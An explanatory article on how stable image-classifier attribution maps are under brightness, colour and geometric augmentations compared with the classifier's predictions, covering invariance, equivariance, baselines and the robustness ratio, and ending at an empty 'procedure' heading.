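# Robustness of attribution maps relative to robustness of the classifier under image augmentation

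## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The classifiers in this literature are mostly convolutional neural networks, which pass small learned filters over the picture in many layers. The usual test set is ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. An attribution map (also called a saliency map or heatmap) gives each pixel a score that represents how much it mattered to one prediction. People use these maps to check what a classifier relied on, but the check is of little use if the map changes whenever the picture is brightened. So researchers brighten, recolour, rotate, shift or rescale a picture, then measure how much the map and the class probability each change, to find out whether the map is more or less stable than the prediction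 it explains.

### The prediction and the map

Take a photograph of a Pomeranian, a small fluffy dog, with a tennis ball beside it. The network computes a raw score $S_c$ for every class $c$, and a last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Suppose a classifier gives an image a probability of 0.9 for the class "pomeranian". The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, so this probability can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the label. It can also fall because another class's score rose, since the softmax denominator includes every class's score. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

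The most direct way to find out which pixels mattered is to cover some of them up. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph of a dog with a ball and recorded the network's output at every position. When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top answer became "tennis ball". Plotting the probability of "pomeranian" by position gives a crude attribution map that anyone can read without a theory of how networks work. The map is slow to make because each position of the square needs its own run of the network.

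### How the methods work

Commonly used methods work backwards from the class output through a trained network, which is usually much quicker. The literature calls them "post-hoc" because they need no retraining.

The simplest of these attribution methods is Gradients, which Simonyan and colleagues applied to deep networks. If a classifier were linear, the weight on each pixel would measure that pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The map shows the size of those derivatives, so a pixel gets a high value if a tiny change to it would change the class score a lot.

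Input x Gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. For a linear model this gives each pixel's exact contribution to the output.

Both can miss pixels that clearly matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a toy case: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, picks a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, and fades from it to the real picture $x$. It adds up the gradients along the way and multiplies by the difference between picture and baseline:

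$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output and $i$ runs over the pixel values. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference in output between the image and the baseline. They also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a pure black pixel, such as one on the Pomeranian's nose, always scores zero, however much the network depends on it. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve baselines for stability and finds that their effects depend on the network, with no systematic pattern across the twelve.

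Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation differ from Gradients mainly in how they treat a ReLU, the standard unit that passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. An ordinary gradient stops at any unit that was off when the network processed the image. Deconvolution, which comes from Zeiler and Fergus, ignores whether the unit was off and stops the backward signal wherever the signal itself is negative. Guided Backpropagation stops it in both cases. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced this rule in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) and got noticeably cleaner maps from it.

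Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) distributes the output score over the input pixels. Starting with the full score at the output, LRP works backward through the network and divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, for instance in proportion to their contributions. The total stays the same in every layer. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines LRP by these constraints and leaves the exact sharing rule open. Later work therefore refers to LRP "composites", which apply different rules in different layers.

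Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes its map from the last convolutional layer rather than from the pixels. It weights each of that layer's activation grids by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the grid, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in some networks, and software stretches it over the photograph, but it separates classes well. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers only the cat, whereas the Guided Backpropagation maps for the two animals look nearly identical. This counts somewhat against Guided Backpropagation, since a map that hardly depends on the class can't explain much about why the network chose that class.

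### Augmentation in training and at test time

An augmentation changes a picture without changing its correct label. Its older use is in training, where engineers add altered copies of the training pictures so that the network learns to recognise a dog even when it is tilted or off-centre. Springenberg and colleagues added mirror images and shifts of up to 5 pixels when they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Their all-convolutional network's error fell from 9.08% to 7.25%.

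At test time, when the network is no longer learning, the experimenter alters a picture and compares the network's output with its output for the original. Zeiler and Fergus did an early version of this with five photographs. The network's output was stable under shifts and rescaling, but generally not under rotation, except for an object with rotational symmetry. They tracked the predictions and the network's internal features, but not attribution maps.

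Whether a change preserves the label depends on the task. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, treats a 30-degree rotation as preserving a picture's content, because a person would still recognise everything in it. It makes a partial exception for questions about spatial relations. Rotating the picture of the Pomeranian doesn't change the label "Pomeranian", but a large enough rotation could change the answer to "is the ball to the left of the dog?"

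Brightening the photograph does not move the dog, so a map that marked its face should still mark the same pixels. Rotating the photograph by 10 degrees moves the face to different pixels, and the marked region should rotate with it. *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, starts from the same requirement for small spatial changes that barely affect the prediction, so the expectation is not limited to convolutional networks.

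Tětková and Hansen (2023) tested this expectation in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*. They used three colour augmentations (brightness, hue, saturation) and three geometric ones (rotation, translation, scaling), and left out any change that would alter the true label. They rotated images by up to 18 degrees in either direction, so the tilted Pomeranian is a fairly mild case. They argue that if the class is the same, the map should give importance to the same part of the object. They asked, "Are visual explanations as robust to augmenting the input image as the predictions?" and found that the explanations were less robust in most of their tests.

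Whether a change in the attribution map is troubling depends on whether the prediction changed too. If the probability of "pomeranian" collapses after the rotation, we should expect the map to change as well. It is troubling if the map changes substantially while the probability stays near 0.9.

### Everyday changes and designed ones

Researchers already knew that maps could change while predictions stayed the same, but the best-known demonstrations involved an adversary. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017; conference version 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for changes too small to see that would alter the map as much as possible without changing the label. Their program adjusted pixel values step by step, with a cap on how much any pixel could change. Across 512 ImageNet photographs, the label never changed and the network's confidence did not change significantly.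 In one photograph of a trailer truck, they shifted the map's focus to a cloud above the truck.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose in advance what the new map should look like. They searched for an altered picture $x_{adv}$ that makes this quantity small:

$$\|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2$$

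The first term pulls the map $h$ towards the target map $h^t$, the second keeps the network's output $g$ close to its original value, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. In their best-known example, an altered picture of a dog looks the same as the original but produces the map of a cat. They ran the search on 100 pictures for each of six attribution methods. Every classification stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about a thousandth.

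These results prove that such images exist, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary changes such as a tilted camera. Finding these images requires detailed access to the network and a particular attribution method to target, while tilting a camera involves neither. The designed changes are also invisible, whereas a 10-degree rotation visibly changes nearly every pixel. A map could plausibly stay stable under rotation but change under an attack, or the reverse.

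Ghorbani and colleagues also ran a control in which they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by the same small amount. With a change of 8 units, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. However, they report that the noise mostly changed local pockets of the maps and did not much change their overall shape. How unstable a map looks therefore depends a good deal on the measure used.

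The prediction can also change while the attribution map stays stable. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted both animals. One photograph doesn't establish much, but it does show that the map can be the more stable of the two, so their stability has to be compared case by case.

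Tětková and Hansen think that failure under everyday changes is more worrying than failure under adversarial ones, because changes such as rotation happen all the time without anyone intending harm. In a medical example from Ghorbani and colleagues, a classifier calls a pathology image malignant, and a clinician uses the area marked by the map to decide where to take a biopsy. In a nearly identical image, also classified as malignant, the map marks a different area. Ghorbani and colleagues had an attacker partly in mind, but a slightly brighter second scan of the same slide would put the clinician in the same position. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still describes gradient-based maps as intrinsically fragile and lists maps that are stable by design as a direction for future work.

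### Stability and faithfulness

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews several meanings of "stability" in this field. Most researchers perturb the input and measure how the importance scores change. At least one group instead perturbs the set of features the explanation selected and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The first meaning applies to attribution maps under augmentation. A map is stable if it stays the same under a colour augmentation and moves with the image under a geometric one.

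Faithfulness is a different property. A faithful map reflects what the network used or, as Selvaraju and colleagues put it, accurately explains the function the network has learned. Tests of faithfulness cover parts of an image and measure how the network's output changes. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 photographs and checked whether the patches that changed the network's score were the ones the maps marked. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the masking results was 0.254 and Guided Backpropagation's was 0.168, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Tětková and Hansen used pixel flipping, which blackens the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks how fast the class probability falls.

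An attribution map can easily be stable under augmentation without giving the user any information about the classifier. For example, a method could ignore the network and always mark a round patch in the centre of the image. Brightening the image or rotating it about its centre would leave the map exactly as it should be.

The opposite case is harder to spot. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* that a network may predict the same class after a rotation but use different evidence. For example, it might recognise an upright dog by its face and a tilted one by the outline of its fur. A faithful map should then change, and a map that stayed on the face would be misleading. They add that matching maps don't prove the network used the same evidence, because the maps may be unfaithful.

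This seems to conflict with the argument in Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, that any faithful explanation must respect a change that doesn't affect the model's output. The two positions are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Crabbé and van der Schaar assume that the model's output is exactly the same before and after the change for every picture. Jiao and colleagues assume only that the predicted class stays the same, which is usually the case when an ordinary network classifies a rotated image.

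Stability and faithfulness may even conflict. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) ranks several ways of turning a program file into an image, and its stability ranking is nearly the reverse of its faithfulness ranking. The image type that ranked first for faithfulness ranked seventh for stability under noise. This is weak evidence for a general trade-off, since malware images look nothing like photographs and one image type did worst on both measures, but it is a reason not to use either score as a substitute for the other.

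If the Pomeranian's map shifts from the face to the ball after the 10-degree rotation, there are at least two possible explanations. The network may now be relying on the ball, or the attribution method may be unreliable. Sundararajan and colleagues faced a version of this problem in 2017, when they could think of no empirical test that separated faults in the model from faults in the method or from side effects of altering the picture. Covering the ball in the rotated photograph with a grey square would help. If the probability of "pomeranian" hardly changes, the map is probably wrong about the ball, though the square is another alteration that the network may handle badly.

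## When should a map stay the same, and when should it move with the image?

Let $x$ be an image, $T$ a change to it such as a rotation, and $e(x)$ the attribution map that some method produces for a fixed class. The map is invariant under $T$ if the altered image has the same map as the original:

$$e(Tx) = e(x)$$

It is equivariant under $T$ if the altered image has the altered map:

$$e(Tx) = T\,e(x)$$

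Equivariance to rotation means that rotating the image and then computing the map gives the same result as computing the map and then rotating it.

Nine pixels are enough to try out both definitions. Take this image:

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 8 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For a classifier, take a bright-spot detector whose score $f$ is the brightest pixel minus the average of the other eight. Here the score is $8 - 1 = 7$. Raising the bright pixel by one unit raises the score by 1, and raising any other pixel by one unit lowers it by 1/8. The gradient is therefore

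$$e(x) = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac18 & 1 & -\tfrac18 \\ -\tfrac18 & -\tfrac18 & -\tfrac18 \\ -\tfrac18 & -\tfrac18 & -\tfrac18 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rotating the image 90 degrees clockwise moves the bright pixel from the top middle to the middle right and leaves the score at 7. The gradient is now 1 at the middle right and −1/8 everywhere else, which is the old map rotated by 90 degrees. The map is therefore equivariant under this rotation but not invariant, because its value at the top middle changed from 1 to −1/8.

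Adding 2 to every pixel of the original raises the bright pixel to 10 and the others to 3, and the score is again 7. The gradient is the same at every pixel as before, so the map is invariant under this change of brightness.

Wang and Wang (2021), in *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation*, split equivariance into two requirements. The map should highlight the same part of the object, and the highlighted area should move with the image. The class being explained should also stay fixed, and Jiao and colleagues include it on both sides of their version of the condition. If a rotation changes the top class from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball", comparing the two top-class maps would mix up a change in the method's output with a change in the class being explained.

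### Which augmentations call for which behaviour

Flips, crops and contrast changes fit the same scheme as the six augmentations that Tětková and Hansen tested, but every expectation about how the map should behave fails in some cases.

| Augmentation | Expected map | Where the expectation breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast | Unchanged | The object fades into its surroundings, or pixels reach pure black or white |
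| Hue, saturation | Unchanged | Colour separates the class from similar classes |
| Flip | Mirrored | The image contains text, or left and right define the class |
| Rotation | Rotated | Orientation defines the class, as with 6 and 9 |
| Translation, crop | Shifted, within the part still in view | The evidence leaves the frame |
| Scaling | Resized | Fine detail disappears, or the edges leave the frame |

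Hue is the most awkward of these. A dog with a slight green tint still looks like a dog, but a strong green tint makes a lemon look like a lime. If the probability of "lemon" then drops and the map changes, neither the network nor the attribution method is wrong. Tětková and Hansen's rule of leaving out changes that alter the true label excludes the lemon, but it doesn't exclude a bird whose plumage has changed colour if a person could still identify it by its shape. The bird's label is still correct, but the network has lost part of its evidence, so a faithful map might well shift from the plumage to the beak.

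*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) offers some evidence on how common such classes are. Random colour changes during training raised accuracy for most classes but lowered it for a significant number. Augmentation also worsened some confusions between classes, often closely related ones and sometimes unrelated ones that look alike. These findings concern training, so they bear only indirectly on maps at test time. They do suggest that tests of maps under hue changes should be examined class by class, since an average would combine the results for dogs and lemons.

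How much an image can be changed also depends on its subject. *Physically informed machine-learning algorithms for the identification of two-dimensional atomic crystals* (2022) is about finding thin flakes of crystal in images. A large change in brightness, contrast or hue can make a flake vanish, so the researchers kept those changes within 10% either way. They rotated the same images by 0 to 360 degrees, because a flake stays visible at any angle. Roughly the opposite is true of photographs of dogs, which tolerate larger changes in colour and brightness but less rotation.

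Flipping a photo of a dog doesn't change its label, but flipping text can, since a mirrored "b" is a "d". Even when the label stays the same, the evidence the network uses may change. A network could recognise a stop sign partly by its letters, for example, and might have to rely on the red octagon when the photograph is mirrored. In that case, a faithful attribution method should not be expected to produce a flipped copy of the original map.

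Unlike the other changes, crops are irreversible. If a crop removes the tennis ball from the Pomeranian's photograph, the new map cannot mark the ball, and the scores on the dog may also change because the dog is the only evidence left. Translation and enlargement also crop the image when they push part of it out of the frame, which is one reason to compare maps only over the area that both images share.

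### Scoring how far a map departs from the ideal

Crabbé and van der Schaar turned the two equations into scores. They start from a symmetry group $\mathcal{G}$, which is a set of changes with three properties: it includes doing nothing, it includes a way to undo each change, and applying any two of its changes in a row gives another change in the set. The rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Their scores average the similarity $s$ over all the changes $g$ in the group:

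$$\mathrm{Inv}_{\mathcal{G}}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} s\big[e(gx),\, e(x)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Equiv}_{\mathcal{G}}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} s\big[e(gx),\, g\,e(x)\big]$$

For maps, $s$ is the cosine similarity. It equals 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other, 0 when the maps are orthogonal, and −1 when one is a negative multiple of the other. A score of 1 means perfect invariance or equivariance for that image.

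Three hypothetical methods each give one pixel of the nine-pixel image a score of 1 and the rest 0. The first always marks the bright spot. Under the four rotations, its Equiv score is 1, but its Inv score is only 0.25 because its map matches the original map only when the rotation is by 0 degrees. The second ignores the image and always marks the top middle pixel, so its Inv score is 1 and its Equiv score is 0.25. The third always marks the centre pixel, like the uninformative central patch in the previous section, and scores 1 on both. A method with no equivariance at all, such as the second, can still have an Equiv score above 0 when the group is small, because the 0-degree rotation always adds a perfect match to the average.

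Wang and Wang's earlier self-consistency score is, like Equiv, an average cosine similarity between the transformed map and the map of the transformed image. They used random geometric transformations and left out the padded corners that rotation creates. Crabbé and van der Schaar extended the idea to any symmetry group, including reorderings of the atoms in a molecule or the words in a bag-of-words text model.

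Some of these groups are enormous, with more than $10^{32}$ members, so they sampled 50 changes per example instead of trying them all. A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) limits the chance that the resulting average is off by $t$ or more:

$$2\exp\left(-\tfrac12 N_{\text{test}} N_{\text{samp}}\, t^2\right)$$

With 1,000 test examples and 50 samples each, the chance of an error of 0.02 or more is below one in 10,000.

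The changes photographers make don't usually form a mathematical group. Two rotations of 18 degrees add up to 36, which is outside the range Tětková and Hansen tested. Brightening can't always be undone, because two different light greys may both become pure white. Partly for this reason, a study of everyday augmentations needs a score that tracks similarity as the change gets stronger.

A second restriction is that Crabbé and van der Schaar assume an exactly invariant network. They note that explanations of other networks, for which the scores can still be computed, should not be perfectly invariant or equivariant, but that a faithful explanation should still score high if the network is nearly invariant.

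### Explanations that have no pixels

Some explanations don't refer to locations in the image, so they should stay the same when the image is rotated. An explanation by example scores each training image by its influence on the prediction. An explanation by concept lists which human-friendly concepts, such as "fur" or "ball", are present. Rotating the picture of the Pomeranian changes neither the list of training images nor the fact that the dog has fur.

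Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate the contrast with a heartbeat recording that a network classifies as abnormal. Shifting the recording in time doesn't change the classification. The stretch of signal that mattered should shift with the recording, because an attribution map shares its coordinates with the input. The most influential training recordings should stay the same, since a list of training examples or concepts doesn't use those coordinates.

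Whether such explanations are invariant depends on what they are computed from. Influence functions, a common example-based method, use the network's loss, which measures how wrong its output is. If the output doesn't change, neither does the loss, so the explanation is invariant without further conditions. Other example-based methods compare the activations of an inner layer, and these are invariant only if that layer is. The same is true of concept explanations, which usually rely on a small classifier trained on an inner layer to detect each concept. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments, concept explanations and activation-based example explanations were invariant when they used an invariant layer and not otherwise.

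Choosing a late layer helps, but probably not enough. In *SEIS* (2026), invariance rises and equivariance falls with depth in the image classifiers and in the encoder of a segmentation network. Training that encoder with geometric augmentation raised the invariance score at its narrowest layer only from about 0.09 to about 0.18.

### Why gradients can be equivariant

The bright-spot detector's gradient moved with the image, and Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that this was not a coincidence. Suppose $T$ is an invertible matrix and $f(Tx) = f(x)$ for every image $x$.

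Add a small change $v$ to the original image. By the definition of the gradient, the score changes by about $\nabla f(x)\cdot v$. In the transformed image the same small change appears as $Tv$, so the score there changes by about $\nabla f(Tx)\cdot Tv$. The scores were equal before the small change and are equal after it, so

$$\nabla f(Tx)\cdot Tv = \nabla f(x)\cdot v$$

for every $v$. Moving $T$ to the other side of the dot product turns it into its transpose, which gives $T^{\top}\nabla f(Tx) = \nabla f(x)$, or

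$$\nabla f(Tx) = (T^{-1})^{\top}\,\nabla f(x)$$

The gradient at the transformed image is the inverse transpose of $T$ times the gradient at the original image, but equivariance requires the multiplier to be $T$ itself. The inverse transpose equals $T$ exactly when $T$ is orthogonal, meaning it preserves lengths and angles. Rotations by 90 degrees, reflections and shifts that wrap around the edge are all orthogonal because they only rearrange pixels.

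Many gradient maps show only the absolute value of each derivative, and these maps need a slightly stronger condition on $T$ than orthogonality. If $T$ only reorders the pixels, taking absolute values before or after applying $T$ gives the same map. The order can matter when an orthogonal $T$ mixes pixels, because it can combine a positive derivative with a negative one.

The derivation compares the score at $x$ with the score at nearby images, so $f(Tx) = f(x)$ must hold for those images too. If a photograph keeps its probability of 0.9 after a rotation but the probabilities of nearby images change, the derivation doesn't constrain the gradients at that photograph. This explains much of why the maps of ordinary networks change even when their predictions stay the same.

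### Two more conditions for Integrated Gradients and occlusion

Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference $x - x'$ between the image and its baseline. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the map is equivariant if, in addition, $T$ leaves the baseline unchanged ($Tx' = x'$) and only reorders pixels.

In the proof, the condition $Tx' = x'$ means that $Tx - x'$ equals $T(x - x')$, and that every image on the path from the baseline to $Tx$ is the transformed version of an image on the path from the baseline to $x$. The gradient result then applies at each point, so the average gradient is also multiplied by $T$. This leaves an elementwise product of two arrays that $T$ has transformed separately. If $T$ only reorders pixels, multiplying the reordered arrays is the same as reordering their product. If $T$ mixes pixels, the two results generally differ. For example,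 the orthogonal transformation that sends $(a, b)$ to $(a-b,\; a+b)/\sqrt2$ sends $(1,1)$ to $(0, \sqrt2)$. Transforming two copies of $(1,1)$ and then multiplying them gives $(0, 2)$, whereas multiplying them first and then transforming the product gives $(0, \sqrt2)$.

The same proof covers Input x Gradient, which amounts to using a baseline of zero and the gradient at the image itself.

A plain black or grey baseline looks the same after a 90-degree rotation, so it meets the first condition, but random noise does not. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's tests on networks built to be exactly invariant, two methods with random baselines, Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation, consistently failed to be equivariant. In one example, a network gives a picture of a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after a transformation, but the Gradient Shap map changes. Since the network treats the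 two pictures identically, the change must come from the method.

A blurred copy of the image, another possible baseline, also changes under rotation, but it rotates with the image, which is sufficient. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proves equivariance for a variant of Integrated Gradients under this weaker condition, for reflections and for rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. Whether the baseline stays the same or transforms with the image, $x - x'$ becomes $T(x - x')$, which is the only property of the baseline that the proof uses.

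Occlusion replaces one pixel at a time with its baseline value and records how far the score falls. If the baseline value is the same at every position, covering a pixel and then rotating the image gives the same result as rotating the image and then covering the corresponding pixel. The network gives the covered image the same score before and after rotation, so the recorded drop moves with the pixel. For the sliding grey square of Zeiler and Fergus, the square's positions must also line up after the image is transformed. They can line up after a rotation by 90 degrees, but after one of 10 degrees an upright square no longer covers the same part of the dog.

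Changes of scale, and rotations by angles other than multiples of 90 degrees, meet these conditions only approximately. After a rotation by 10 degrees, most new pixels fall between old ones, and software fills them in by blending neighbours, so $T$ mixes pixels instead of permuting them. Blending can also change the score. Shifting the nine-pixel image sideways by half a pixel, with neighbours averaged, spreads the 8 into two pixels of 4.5 and lowers the bright-spot score from 7 to about 3.1. For reasons like this, Crabbé and van der Schaar tested only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, even on a network designed for steps of 45 degrees. When they tested shifts of small clothing pictures, they first added a black border of 10 pixels so that nothing would fall off the edge.

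Scaling has the further problem that the map may not scale with the image. Suppose an enlargement turns each pixel into a block of four identical ones and never changes the score. Raising one original pixel is then equivalent to raising all four copies together, so the four new derivatives must add up to the old one, but the split between them is not determined. One copy could have the whole derivative and the other three zero, and the map would look quite different from an enlarged version of the original. Shrinking is worse because it discards detail and so has no inverse.

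A map can also fail by staying still when it should move. Vision transformers cut an image into a fixed grid of square patches, and *DAVE* describes grid-like patterns in their attributions that hardly depend on the input. When a photograph of a dog is shifted by a few pixels, these patterns stay in place instead of moving with the dog.

### Brightness and contrast

For colour augmentations the pixels stay where they are, and the derivation comes down to two short cases. In the first, adding a constant $c$ to every pixel leaves the score unchanged for every image: $f(x + c) = f(x)$. A network that began by subtracting each image's own average brightness would behave like this. Taking the gradient of both sides gives

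$$\nabla f(x + c) = \nabla f(x)$$

The Gradients map is invariant. Input x Gradient is not, because its first factor has changed ($\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel):

$$(x + c)\odot\nabla f(x + c) = (x + c)\odot\nabla f(x)$$

Each pixel's score shifts by $c$ times its derivative. A pixel that was pure black always scored zero before, but can now have any score.

In the second case, multiplying every pixel by a positive number $a$ leaves the score unchanged, so that $f(ax) = f(x)$. This is a simple form of contrast change, and the general result applies with $T$ equal to multiplication by $a$, whose inverse transpose is division by $a$:

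$$\nabla f(ax) = \tfrac{1}{a}\nabla f(x)$$

The gradient shrinks by a factor of $a$ while the image grows by the same factor, so Input x Gradient stays exactly the same.

We can check this on the nine pixels by changing the score to the brightest pixel divided by the average of the others, which gives a score of 8. The gradient is 1 at the bright spot and −1 elsewhere, and Input x Gradient is 8 at the spot and −1 elsewhere. Doubling every pixel halves the gradient to 1/2 at the spot and −1/2 elsewhere, but leaves the score and Input x Gradient unchanged.

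In theory, each method handles one change perfectly but not the other, and Input x Gradient's failure is more serious because it changes the map's pattern. The Gradients map only shrinks by a uniform factor, which doesn't affect cosine similarity, correlation or the ranking of the top 1,000 pixels. This difference fits Tětková and Hansen's measurements on ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. Brightness was the only one of their six augmentations under which Input x Gradient was clearly less stable than plain Gradients. The Gradients map was also far from invariant, though, so the extra factor of $x + c$ can explain only the gap between the two methods.

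Real networks can't satisfy the contrast premise for every image. If halving the contrast never changed the score, repeated halving would make any image nearly black without changing its score. Every image would then have the same score as a black one, unless the score jumped suddenly at black. The premise can hold over a limited range of contrasts around a given photograph, which is enough for the gradient results at that photograph. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline depends on the whole path from black to the image, so even invariance over a wide range of contrasts isn't enough to determine how its map behaves.

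Some changes of hue and saturation are close to a third case, in which the same matrix $M$ mixes the red, green and blue values within each pixel. If the score is unaffected, the three derivatives at each pixel are multiplied by the inverse transpose of $M$. Input x Gradient, summed over the three colours, therefore stays the same, because the two matrices cancel in the dot product. The gradient's pattern is guaranteed to stay the same only if $M$ preserves lengths.

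### The input-shift test and the choice of reference point

Suppose we subtract 8 from every pixel of the nine-pixel image, as if the software stored white as 0 and darker shades as negative numbers. The bright-spot score, in its original form as a difference, is still 7, and so is the sum of the Input x Gradient map. But the map now marks the other eight pixels instead of the bright spot, because the spot's value is 0, which makes its attribution 0, while each of the others has an attribution of $-7 \times (-\tfrac18) = \tfrac78$.

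Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, did much the same with handwritten digits. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of white digits on black, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then they made a second network for images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. Each unit in the first layer computes $w\cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds its weights and $b$ is a constant. If the shift is $m$, replacing $b$ with $b - w\cdot m$ cancels it:

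$$w\cdot(x + m) + b - w\cdot m = w\cdot x + b$$

From there on the two networks are identical. They give the same output for every digit, with an accuracy of 98.3%. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should therefore give both the same map, a requirement they call input invariance.

Gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed, but Input x Gradient failed. Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data. That value moved from 0 to −1 along with the images, so the difference between image and baseline stayed the same, and so did the map. When the baseline was a fixed array of zeros, the map changed and the method failed. One form of LRP also failed, because it measures relevance from zero.

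The black baseline owed its success to the uniform shift. Kindermans and colleagues next added a checkered pattern in place of a constant, again with a second network that cancelled it exactly. Now the darkest value no longer tracked the shift at each pixel, and the checkered pattern showed up in the Integrated Gradients maps for both baselines. They could even choose what would appear. To make Input x Gradient display a picture $\hat{s}$, they solved $(x + m)\odot\nabla f(x) = \hat{s}$ for the shift:

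$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\nabla f(x)} - x$$

When $\hat{s}$ was a hand-drawn cat, the explanation for a handwritten digit showed a cat. The shift was limited to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible.

This test changes the network to match the image, whereas an augmentation test, such as brightening a photograph, uses one network throughout. The algebra applies to augmentation only if that network already ignores the shift. This test is cleaner in one respect, since the outputs are identical by construction and a changed prediction can't explain a changed map.

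Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that the failures come from treating the image and its reference point, the baseline, differently. The black baseline shifts with the input and the zero baseline doesn't, so Tan considers the comparison unfair. When Tan repeated the experiment with a uniform shift of 0.5 and moved the zero baseline by the same amount, the method produced the original map again.

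The principle behind this is older than the dispute. Whether a thermometer reads in Celsius or Fahrenheit should make no difference to how much the temperature mattered to a forecast. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, state the formal version, Affine Scale Invariance. If $T$ multiplies one input by a nonzero number and adds a constant, an attribution method $A$ should satisfy

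$$A(x, x', f) = A(Tx,\, Tx',\, f\circ T^{-1})$$

The image, the baseline and the model all change together. The new model, $f\circ T^{-1}$, undoes the change and then applies $f$, like the second network in the input-shift test. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that stretching an input or adding a constant to it in this way leaves the attributions unchanged for the method from economics on which Integrated Gradients is based. Stretching multiplies the input's distance from the baseline by some factor and divides its derivative by the same factor, so the two cancel, and an added constant drops out of the difference between input and baseline. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) checks whether rescaling six features of each house before training distorted the attributions for house prices in New Taipei City. The feature values looked quite different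 after rescaling, but the attributions were identical.

Tan reports that moving the baseline did not restore the map for a cross-shaped shift. This seems to conflict with the principle, which applies to each pixel separately and so allows a different constant for each. If the second network cancels the cross exactly, adding the same cross to the baseline must make the two maps agree. The failure more likely comes from some detail of the experiment than from Integrated Gradients.

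The objection succeeds against the claim that Integrated Gradients is simply unreliable. It doesn't help people who use a baseline without thinking about it, and Kindermans and colleagues were worried about them too, because users must choose the reference point and different choices produce visibly different maps. An all-zero baseline isn't always black, either. Tan's own MNIST networks used pixel values from −0.42 to 2.82, so an array of zeros was a dark grey image. Input x Gradient gives users no choice, because its reference is whatever shade the software stores as zero.

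For the brightened Pomeranian, the right baseline depends on the question. If the question is why the photograph scores higher than a black frame, the baseline should stay black, and we should expect the map to change because every pixel is now further from black. If the question is which part of the dog mattered, we have no reason to want that change, and we can brighten the baseline by the same amount as the image. Running the test both ways would help identify the cause of any instability. If the map is stable only when the baseline moves with the image, the fixed baseline caused the instability. If the map changes either way, the gradients have changed, so the network can't be exactly invariant to brightness around those images.

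## How is the robustness ratio computed?

Tětková and Hansen made an augmentation gradually stronger and tracked how much the attribution map and the class probability changed from their starting values. They then divided the map's robustness score by the probability's to get the robustness ratio, $S$. A value below 1 means that the prediction is more stable than the map.

### The procedure

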